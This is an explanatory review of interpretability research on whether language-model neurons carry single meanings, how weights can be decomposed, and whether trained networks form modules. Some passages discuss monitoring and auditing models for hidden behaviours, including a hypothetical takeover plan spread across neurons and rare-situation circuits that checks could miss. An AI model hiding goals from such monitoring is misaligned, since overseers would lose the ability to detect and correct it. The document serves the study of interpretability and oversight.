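In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A neuron's positive activations count as one pole and its negative activations as another, so a neuron that responds to boats when positive and to tax law when negative could count as two poles with one main job each.

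In the audit, Cammarata checked whether the passages that activate a pole have something in common. The answer depends on how weak an activation one includes. Strong activations of a "Titanic" neuron come from text about the ship, while weak ones also come from text about other voyages and the steam engines of the period. He also found mistakes in the tools. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because it often fires just before the word "boat", and the tool considered only the preceding text. When he examined smaller samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He treats all these figures as rough and says they depend on what one counts as a single thing.

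Recent figures are also hard to compare with older ones. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using modern AI tools on the same model, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons. The newsletter thezvi cautions against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The 90% comes from a different model, and the tools and the standard for success also changed.

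In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) use a more explicit procedure on a newer Qwen model. For each neuron, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then group these patterns into modes. Most neurons have a single mode, or one mode that accounts for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, and it has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

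AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in two ways. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy to pass, since the description "text about ships" would distinguish passages about the Titanic from random text even if the neuron responded to no other ship. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activations simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable.

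*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention "John".

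In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its output also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. These results weaken an old objection to studying neurons, that facts spread over many of them would be unreadable.

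### What counts as one meaning, and what is left out

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him as calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability" and reports that several of the examples still look polysemantic to him.

With enough imagination, a person can find something that any two things share. The V-shape account is less open to this objection than most because it predicts new cases, such as a response to a pool table, which "cats or cars" gives no reason to expect. The "iy" neuron is a weaker example. Its history explains why it responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell which of them is in the text. Similarly, the "John" neuron has a single output, but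 its activation doesn't show whether the model is answering about software or scripture.

Cammarata replies that why things share a neuron matters more than how many meanings one counts. He is right if the question is whether networks mix features arbitrarily, and his evidence suggests they do this less often than the field had assumed. But Nanda's stricter standard is the useful one for someone monitoring a model, because they need to know which meaning is active at that moment.

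Nanda's other objection is that researchers might understand some of what every neuron does and still miss what matters. In an example from the *Hindustan Times*, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and the plan would not appear in either neuron's description.

Tigges and colleagues offer some evidence about how much their account leaves out. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the network, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. But loss can rise only slightly even when many circuits are missing. Lucius Bushnaq argues in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that destroying 95% of the circuits in a model like GPT-4 could leave its output much the same, because the remaining 5% might handle most common words roughly correctly. A plan that matters only in unusual situations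 could easily be among the missing circuits, since removing it would barely affect the average loss.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition describes a network's weights, which do the computing, whereas neurons and autoencoder latents describe activations, which are the results. It tries to split the weights into simple pieces so that the network needs only a few of them for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a new version of the method to a complete, though small, language model. That version builds on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025).

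A weight matrix W turns one list of activations into another. The method rewrites it as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, vᵢ, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, uᵢ. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition. The pieces also don't have to correspond to individual neurons.

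Many sums would add up to the same matrix, so the researchers need a way to choose among them. They train another network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each word the model processes. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. To check this, they multiply each piece by a number m between g and 1 and compare the model's output with the original. The training objective is

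Loss = β₁·(error under the worst removals) + β₂·(error under random removals) + β₃·(total importance) + β₄·(frequency of use) + β₅·(size of Δ),

where the β values set how much each term counts. The first two terms require the important pieces to reproduce the model's behaviour whatever happens to the others. The third keeps the number of important pieces low, and the fourth discourages pieces that combine several jobs and so come into use too often.

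The new version differs from its predecessor mainly in the first and fourth terms. The method searches for the combination of pieces judged unimportant whose removal does the most damage. Suppose one piece raises the score of the word "cat" by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would be classed as unnecessary under a looser test. But removing only one changes the output, so this method counts both as important.

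This is a problem for circuits like those of Arora and colleagues, who tested theirs by averaging out everything else at the same time. That test would miss two neurons outside the circuit that cancelled each other. In a post accompanying *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that worst-case removal seemed important for finding which pieces mattered, and that this casts some doubt on smaller networks that other methods have extracted.

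The researchers studied a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition ended with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were needed for any one word. Most pieces could be interpreted from the text that activated them. The method also worked on attention layers, where it found pieces that span several attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. As a demonstration, the researchers used what they had learned to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons.

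The reconstruction is less impressive. The loss rose about 5%, from 2.71 in the original model to 2.84 with random removals. The original had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training computation. The 2.9% rise that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore also be more significant than it sounds, though the two models are very different.

The worst-case results are poorer still. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals and measured how far the output moved from the original model's, on a scale where zeroing every weight matrix gives 67. The removals found in a 20-step search moved it by 0.8, but those found in a 160-step search moved it by 25. Removing certain combinations of pieces that the method labelled unimportant can therefore change the output substantially. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be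 desirable, but this result leaves their pieces far from a full account of the model. They also saw signs that some pieces did two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the incoming activations pointed along vᵢ or against it. Cammarata separates neurons into poles for much the same reason.

Networks can be trained to have weights that are easier to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied a transformer with few non-zero weights and found that 12–31% of those weights had a single short description. Developers don't normally train large models this way, so the result is better evidence of what training could produce than of how existing agents are organised.

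### From readable parts to goals

Researchers have not settled on one of these units. Neurons require no extra training and are part of the model itself. Autoencoders can find features that no single neuron represents. Parameter decomposition describes the computation most directly, but it has worked only on a small language model. For some questions, the right unit may be larger than any of these, such as a subspace that carries out a whole function. Parts that are easy to interpret can also be badly organised. If several unconnected neurons do one job, the network is fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

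Readable neurons are already useful for checking models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering behaviour with neurons works about as well as with trained methods, and that an auditor can use neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models that researchers have altered. Neurons are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For part of this work, the researchers found where to look by comparing each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. An auditor looking for a goal that developed during ordinary training would not have this comparison.

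Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now concentrates on monitoring models' internal activations and finding the causes of particular incidents of misbehaviour. Such investigations often depend on knowing what a model was representing when it acted, which a list of its parts doesn't show.

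Suppose researchers find a neuron in a maze agent and correctly describe it as "the reward is on the left". The route planner could use this neuron to choose a destination, while the rule follower could use it in a single rule for turning left at the next fork. The description would be accurate in both agents, so researchers would still have to intervene on the neuron to tell them apart.

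## Do trained networks divide into parts with separate functions?

A complete list of what each neuron responds to would not show whether the neurons form larger parts with separate functions. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a Berkeley thesis, argues that people can read a network as a multi-step program only if its parts work independently enough to be understood one at a time.

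A network has structural modularity if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It has functional modularity if disabling one part harms one ability and spares the others. Neither guarantees the other, because two weakly connected halves of a network might both contribute to every ability, and two independent functions might use the same neurons but different directions in activation space.

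### Groups in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which neurons are points and weights are the lines between them. They took each weight's absolute value as the strength of the connection, and scored a division of the neurons into k groups by its normalised cut:

n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + Wₖ/Vₖ.

Here Wᵢ is the total strength of the connections that leave group i. Vᵢ is the sum of the strengths of all the connections at each neuron in the group, so a connection between two members counts twice. A low score means that most of the connection strength is within groups rather than between them.

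Suppose neurons A and B feed into neurons C and D. The connections A–C and B–D have strength 5, while A–D and B–C have strength 1. If A is grouped with C and B with D, the connections leaving each group have a total strength of 2 and each V is 12, so the n-cut is 2/12 + 2/12 = 1/3. Grouping A with D and B with C gives 10/12 + 10/12 = 5/3. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives roughly the proportion of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, which is 1/6 for the better division and 5/6 for the worse one.

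A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all, so the researchers used a standard clustering algorithm to find a good division into 12 groups. A network could also score low just because training had made a few weights large and left the rest near zero. It would then have fewer strong connections to cut, however those connections are arranged. To rule this out, the researchers compared each network with copies in which they had shuffled the weights within each layer. In the four-neuron example, a shuffle might give both of A's connections strength 5 and both of B's strength 1. The best division into two groups would then score about 1.1.

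Untrained versions of the handwritten-digit networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. After ordinary training, the networks averaged 10.02, against 10.17 for their shuffled copies. The difference was larger, 8.35 against 9.25, in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and then pruned of 90% of their weights. In both cases, each of the five networks scored lower than all 50 of its shuffled copies. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers each scored lower than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies.

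The grouping seems to come from learning something, since it appeared in networks that memorised random labels for random images but not in networks that failed to learn them. But some trained networks lack it. Pruned small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, were no more clustered than shuffled versions of themselves, and a common penalty on the size of weights made some networks much less clustered than their shuffled versions.

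The effect is also modest. A score of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. These networks are more clustered than expected by chance, but their groups are still heavily connected to each other.

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such groups do distinct jobs. They disabled a group's neurons in one layer and compared the damage with that from disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons in that layer. Disabling a group caused unusually severe damage more often than expected, though in many networks the average group mattered no more than a random set. A single artificial image could often excite a whole group strongly, which suggests that its neurons respond to related features. But disabling a group did not selectively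 harm the network's ability to recognise particular kinds of object. The wiring is therefore useful for deciding where to look for specialised parts, but it is weak evidence that a network has them.

### Which weights does a task need?

Before that work, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that grouping neurons could fail to separate a network's functions, because a neuron may be little more than a wire that several computations share. So they looked for the weights that each function needs. They froze a trained network, chose one task and trained a mask that either kept or deleted each weight. A penalty on keeping weights favoured masks that deleted every weight the task didn't need.

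Researchers wanted to know whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse the same weights when a function is needed twice. To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations. They then used masks to identify the weights each operation needed. The two sets of weights overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in between, so the networks had specialised to some extent.

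To test whether networks reuse parts, the researchers trained them to compute both a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A single adder could have computed both sums. In a recurrent network, deleting the weights that the mask for a + b had kept reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% but left accuracy on c + d at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice. The result was much the same when the researchers presented the sums one after the other, which would have given a single adder time to compute both.

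Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing an adder is difficult because both pairs of numbers would have to reach it in the same format. In a standard network, the weights that move information also transform it.

Networks that translated commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves had a similar problem. The researchers trained a mask on examples in which "jump" appeared only on its own, while other commands appeared in combinations. The mask deleted almost half of the output weights for jumping, and the remaining network did badly on combinations with "jump". If the network had applied one rule for "twice" to every command, the examples with other commands should have preserved the weights needed for "jump twice". The network seems to have relied partly on weights for particular combinations, much as the rule follower relies on rules for particular places in a maze.

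*Break It Down* (2023) later used a similar method and found mixed results. Some networks had a separate subnetwork for each of a task's two subroutines. In another network, one subroutine had a small subnetwork and the other was more spread out.

The two adders show that separable parts can do the same job. Disabling either one leaves the other working, so they pass the usual test for functional modularity. In Kumar and colleagues' terms, the network is fractured. A maze agent with two independent route-finders would also pass the test, and improving one route-finder would leave the other unchanged.

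### Three nested tests

Functions can also be separable without having their own neurons or weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for separate subspaces, which are sets of directions in the space of a layer's activations. They train a matrix Q that turns the activations h into three blocks of numbers:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

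The block z_A should contain what task A needs and z_B what task B needs, while z_rest holds everything else. To test the division, the researchers set one block to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations with the inverse of Q, and let the network continue. They do this with three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it can separate tasks only if they depend on different neurons.
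- An orthogonal transformation can also rotate the space, so it can separate tasks that depend on perpendicular sets of directions.
- An invertible linear transformation can also stretch and skew the space, so the directions for the two tasks need not be perpendicular. The researchers limit how extreme the distortion can be.

Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is invertible, so each test is more permissive than the one before. The maze agent with activations a₁ = L + W and a₂ = L − W would fail the permutation test, because each neuron's activation depends on both the reward's side (L) and the wall (W). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates L and W. If the activations were a₁ = L + W and a₂ = W, no rotation would separate them, because their directions would be only 45 degrees apart, but a general invertible linear map would, because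 a₁ − a₂ = L.

Success requires a double dissociation, in which disabling A's block harms task A and spares B, while disabling B's block does the reverse. The double-dissociation index is

DDI = max(0, min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B)),

where S_A is the fall in accuracy on task A when A's own block is disabled, and C_A is the fall on task A when B's block is disabled. The index takes the smaller of the intended effects and subtracts the larger of the side effects, so one strong result can't compensate for a weak one.

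Saha and colleagues applied it to networks that see moving coloured dots and, depending on a cue, report either the motion or the colour. The intact networks averaged 87.2% on both tasks. Disabling the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, while disabling the colour block reduced it to 84.6% on motion and 55.8% on colour. The smaller of the two intended falls was 31.4 percentage points and the larger of the two side effects was 3.6, so these averages give an index of about 0.28. That is fairly high for these tasks, because a network that guesses between two possible answers is right half the time, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Only the general linear map achieved this separation, while permutations and rotations scored close to zero.

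The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, each trained on 11 tasks that neuroscientists use to study cognition. An input specifies which task the network should do. The researchers concentrated on two tasks that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the function that turns negative values into zero, while others used tanh, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1.

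Earlier work had concluded that tanh networks lack modules, because few of their neurons favour one task. In Saha and colleagues' networks, 74% of softplus neurons varied much more during one of the two tasks than during the other, against 30% of tanh neurons. The index gave these results:

| Network | By neuron | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
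| tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Training a permutation to find a better assignment of neurons in the tanh networks raised their score only to 0.08. These networks have separable parts for the two tasks, but disabling neurons would not reveal them. In the softplus networks, the two tasks already use separate neurons.

The slight fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks shows that the search does not always find the best general linear map. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best general linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. A network with separate parts may therefore get a low index because the search failed.

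### Separation in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces for content and style in image models, using photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, they compared each image with its nearest neighbours in each subspace. After they applied a general linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and only 1.1 for groups of neurons. The corresponding ratios for content were 5.3, 2.6 and 1.0. Most of the other architectures showed a similar pattern, but the ResNet family barely separated style.

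For language models, they separated syntax from semantics. A sentence's syntactic match has the same grammatical structure but different words, and its semantic match is a paraphrase. They scored the intended subspace's advantage in finding a match, from 0 for none to 1 if only that subspace could find it. In GPT-2 XL, groups of neurons scored 0 for both syntax and semantics when only the nearest neighbour counted. A rotation raised the scores to 0.85 for syntax and 0.48 for semantics, and a general linear map raised them to 0.95 and 0.79. Paraphrases often share words, which makes the semantic match easier to find.

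The vision and language results rest on retrieval, whereas researchers tested the recurrent networks by ablation. The language results therefore show that GPT-2 XL represents syntax and semantics separably, but not that it uses them separately. In the dot-watching networks, a single direction in the activations predicted the strength of the motion well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

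The causal evidence for separation is better in language models, where it concerns neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference in answers. They then took the 0.1% of neurons most important for one task, replaced their activations with those from the other problem in the pair, and measured performance on every other task.

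Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The neurons for language were the most selective, with accuracy falling by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 points elsewhere. Some tasks within a domain are closely related, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which probably raises the within-domain average. Shared vocabulary is less likely to explain the larger drop within domains, because GPT-2, which can represent the meanings of physical and social words but could not solve the reasoning problems, showed only a broad division between language and everything else.

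The evidence for separate parts is weaker for functions within language than for broad domains. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared ten tasks in five models and found little overlap between the circuits for grammatical tasks and those for tasks such as reasoning. But the circuits for different grammatical tasks also overlapped little, so the models had no single grammar circuit. These circuits still performed one another's tasks better than the non-grammatical circuits did, which suggests that they share some mechanisms. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which borrows its categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, found that targeted damage could isolate circuits for distinct language functions, but that the resulting patterns of impairment were heavily entangled.

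### Can the search create the separation it finds?

A method that searches for a separation might produce one that the network does not use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied tests that match a network to a proposed algorithm by learning a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They showed that if the map can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In one experiment, even language models with random weights matched the algorithm perfectly. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this result, which is a good reason for Saha and colleagues' restriction.

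Linear methods can still mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how changing a subspace can alter behaviour through a normally dormant pathway. Suppose a maze agent has two activations. The first is 1 when the reward is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, but no later layer uses it. The second would make the agent turn left if it rose, but it always stays at 0. The activations are therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

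A researcher now patches the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2, from a run with the reward on the left into one with the reward on the right, which gives (0, 1). The rise in the second activation makes the agent turn left, so the diagonal seems to carry the reward's location, although the agent never uses that direction in normal runs. Ablation can have the same problem, since removing the diagonal component from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also changes the second activation. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in language models.

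Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the dot-watching networks, the trained maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The method also failed, as it should, to separate pairs of cognitive tasks that share much of their computation. The highest index for these pairs under any linear setting was 0.052, against 0.704 for the unrelated pair. In the vision model, shuffled labels produced almost no separation, and the method could not separate an image's exact content from the digit it showed, since the content determines the digit.

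These controls make it unlikely that flexibility alone explains the results. They are less effective against dormant pathways, because a misleading direction has to correlate with the real task, and a random map or shuffled answers would remove that correlation. The researchers reduced this risk by training each block to contain enough information for its task, without directly training it to cause damage when removed, and by measuring the damage on new trials. However, they saved the version of each map that did best on an approximation of the index, so there was still some selection for damage.

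An untrained network, like the random ones Heap and colleagues used, would be another useful control, particularly for the retrieval results. An untrained vision model might preserve differences in colour and texture that a linear map could separate.

### Separate tasks and separate goals

Even if an agent really has separate parts for two tasks, its goals may not be separate from its beliefs. Each block in the cognitive networks might mix its own aim, picture of the stimuli and decision rule. An agent that plays both chess and maze games could have separate parts for the two games and still be a rule follower in each.

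To test whether a network uses separate parts for different functions within one task, researchers need to measure each function separately. Disabling either the goal or the map would stop a maze agent from reaching the reward, so a drop in its success rate would not show which one was disabled. If the two are separate, an agent without its goal should still be able to predict which moves a wall would block, while an agent without its map should still head towards the reward but walk into walls.

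Han and colleagues' social tasks don't provide this test. Some require the model to infer what a person in a story believes or wants, but the neurons that matter for those answers could be quite different from whatever determines the model's own aims.

Comparisons between tasks could also miss the most important part of an agent. In the dot-watching networks, disabling the remaining block, z_rest, reduced accuracy to about 72% on both motion and colour, so it contained or supported something that both tasks needed. If an agent had a single planner or overall goal that served all its tasks, disabling it would harm them all. Finding it would not raise the index, because a double dissociation can identify only parts that the tasks do not share.

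## When does training produce modules, and when a tangle?

A network trained on a task with separable parts does not always develop separate modules. Biologists face a related puzzle, because brains and metabolic networks contain modules but simulations of evolution usually produce tangled networks. Researchers have drawn two explanations from those simulations, one based on how goals change and the other on a penalty for connections.

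### Changing goals and costly connections

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that modules evolve when goals keep changing but go on sharing the same subproblems. In one simulation they evolved logic circuits with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and alternated between two goals:

G₁ = (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

G₂ = (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

Kashtan and Alon found that a fixed goal produced tangled circuits, while alternating between two goals produced modular ones. The goals were G₁, (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w), and G₂, (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 and w = 1, the first XOR gives 1 and the second gives 0, so the right answer is 0 under G₁ and 1 under G₂. A circuit with one block for each XOR and a final block that combines them can switch goals by changing only the final block. In a tangled circuit, switching goals is likely to disturb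 the XORs too.

Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues later reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly (*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, 2009), and used it to explain why changing goals can also speed up evolution. But the effect may be fragile. An informal attempt to replicate a neural-network version of the 2005 experiment produced tangled networks whether or not the goals changed. This may be because switching repeatedly between the same two goals favours any network that is good at that particular switch, including a tangled one.

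Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, showed that modules can evolve under a fixed goal if selection also penalises connections. Their networks received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether both the left half and the right half contained a pattern of interest. In 50 trials, evolution selected only for correct answers. In another 50, it also selected some of the time for a low connection cost, the sum of the squared lengths of all the connections.

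After 25,000 generations, the left and right inputs belonged to different modules in 56% of the trials with a penalty and in none of the trials without one. The median network was 100% accurate with the penalty and 98% accurate without it. The researchers then took perfectly accurate networks of both kinds and changed the goal from "both halves" to "either half". Networks with the penalty adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

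To find out why selecting for accuracy was not enough to produce modularity, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selecting for accuracy alone does not favour modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, which is why also selecting for low cost favours modularity. Adding a connection cost increased modularity even on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels, though by less than on the divisible task.

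Ordinary gradient training applies neither pressure. Developers usually mix all the tasks together throughout training, so the goal never changes, and they penalise extra connections little or not at all. The networks that learned addition twice show that shared subproblems are not enough by themselves to produce modules. If developers train on one goal after another instead, the network tends to lose what it learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). The evidence that changing goals produce modules therefore still comes mainly from simulated evolution.

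Connection costs are easier to transfer, because a developer can add a connection cost to the loss. Early results were mixed, but more recent ones are better. Among the early studies, Clune and colleagues cite one from 1992, in which Jacobs and Jordan made trained networks more modular by favouring short connections, and one from 2001, in which Bullinaria failed to reproduce this with other learning algorithms.

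### A module for each direction of movement

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, added a connection cost to reinforcement learning. Their agents moved around small grids. In one task the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and in another it had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. A third task put the obstacles in a three-dimensional grid. The network received the positions of objects relative to the agent and had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

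The researchers assigned each neuron a position on a plane, with one row for each layer, and added this term to the loss:

L = λ Σ log((d − d₀)|w| + 1).

The sum covers every weight w, and d is the distance between the two neurons it connects. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d₀ adjusts how much a connection's length matters compared with the size of its weight. The penalty is larger for long connections than for short ones, and the logarithm makes it smaller for one strong connection than for several weak ones. If d − d₀ is 1, two weights of size 1 add 2 log 2, or about 1.39, to the sum, but a single weight of size 2 adds log 3, or about 1.10.

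Occasionally during training, the researchers also swapped strongly connected neurons with others in their layer when this reduced the penalty. Finally, they deleted the weakest weights and trained the network a while longer without the penalty.

As the penalty increased, the networks separated into one part for each axis of movement. Horizontal positions fed into the left and right moves, and vertical positions into the up and down moves. To detect these parts automatically, the researchers started with the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups with more internal connection strength than chance would produce. It tended to split modules, so they merged neighbouring groups for as long as this raised the sum of two scores. One measures how much of a group's connection strength stays inside it, and the other measures how well the groups match sets of neurons whose activations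 rise and fall together.

Disabling a module by setting all its parameters to −50 showed what it did. In one key-finding agent, disabling the vertical module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a three-dimensional agent, disabling another module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. The separation was less complete under a weaker penalty, where disabling the horizontal module reduced left and right moves by only 42%. Agents with a disabled module reached the goal less often in the obstacle tasks, but their moves were no more likely to end in failure, so the remaining modules still worked.

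At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average reward was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the three-dimensional one and only 0.8% lower in the key task, but the networks had at least about 90% fewer parameters. Penalising connections had made Clune and colleagues' networks more accurate, perhaps because evolution had difficulty finding good networks and the penalty left it fewer connections to tune. Gradient descent could already solve the grid tasks without a penalty.

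Each of these modules contains part of the goal's position and part of the decision about where to move, so none of them is a goal or a map. In the key task, both modules used the information about which key was the target. A developer who wanted to send the agent somewhere else would have to change both modules. The penalty divided the network along the same lines as the task, in which moving left is largely independent of moving up. These tasks don't test whether an agent's goal is ever independent enough of its map for a penalty to separate them.

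Sparse networks can be useful even when they don't divide into modules. In the video game Pong, the same training produced a single module, but it had few enough connections for Soligo and colleagues to see how the agent played. It relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle, which would have made it vulnerable to an opponent with a different style of play. When they retrained it without that input, its performance fell only slightly.

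### Sparsity without a layout

Training may not need distances between neurons to produce modules. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, penalised weights without giving neurons positions. Their networks received two binary numbers, a and b, and learned to compute five things at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The main penalty, called L1, is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and tends to reduce unneeded weights to zero. The more familiar L2 penalty is proportional to the square of each weight, so it shrinks weights but seldom removes them.

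The researchers then deleted weights one at a time to find which ones each rule needed. They measured how much each deletion changed the rule's output and kept at most the top quarter of the weights in each layer. In networks trained without a penalty, the remaining weights did not fully preserve the rule. With a strong L1 penalty, far fewer weights preserved nearly all the accuracy. An L2 penalty of the same nominal strength left larger and less accurate subnetworks than the L1 penalty did.

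Each subnetwork did worse on the other rules, but the method partly guarantees this. The five rules have separate output neurons, so a weight that leads only to the outputs for ab cannot affect a + b, and the procedure always deletes it from the addition subnetwork.

The hidden layers are better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored each important weight by how much its influence was concentrated on a single rule. Under a strong L1 penalty, the median score in the deepest hidden layer rose from 0.52 early in training to 0.88 at the end. Without a penalty, it ended at 0.28. The first layer stayed much less specialised throughout, which makes sense if all five rules need similar information about the inputs. A good division of labour may therefore include a large part that the rules share.

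The researchers also ran the addition subnetwork on a and b, then fed its output, along with a, to the multiplication subnetwork. This combination computed a(a + b) without retraining, and under strong penalties it did at least as well as the full network. Computing a² and ab separately and adding the results also worked.

A component that works on another component's output is better evidence of a real function than one that merely survives deletion. But the researchers connected the parts themselves and rounded each intermediate answer to zeros and ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the network uses its own adder when it computes a(a + b). The earlier networks with two adders are a reason to doubt that it does.

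Other penalties act on the information that groups of neurons share. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, divided a recurrent network's neurons into groups in advance. A second network estimated how much the activity of one group revealed about the other, and training reduced this amount while improving performance on the task. When the task was to remember two independent bits, the network developed clear functional modules but only moderately modular wiring, and the activations separated earlier in training than the weights did. Someone who inspected only the wiring could therefore miss an existing division. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modular wiring from a penalty based on the effects of noise.

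### One skull, two networks

All these methods add a pressure towards modules. Kumar and colleagues' skull shows what can happen without that pressure, when training only needs to get the output right. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to be both fractured and entangled. The opposite, which they call a unified factored representation, has one mechanism for each regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, and keeps independent features apart.

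Picbreeder showed users 15 images at a time and made the next set by randomly changing the weights of the networks behind the images they picked, occasionally adding neurons or connections. Other users could continue from any published image. To compare this process with gradient descent, the researchers rearranged the evolved skull network into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then reset its weights to random values and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce every pixel of the skull.

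In the Picbreeder network, one weight controls how far the mouth opens, and another makes the skull wink. Most changes to single weights leave the image looking like a symmetrical skull. In the gradient-trained network, such changes usually distort the image and break its symmetry.

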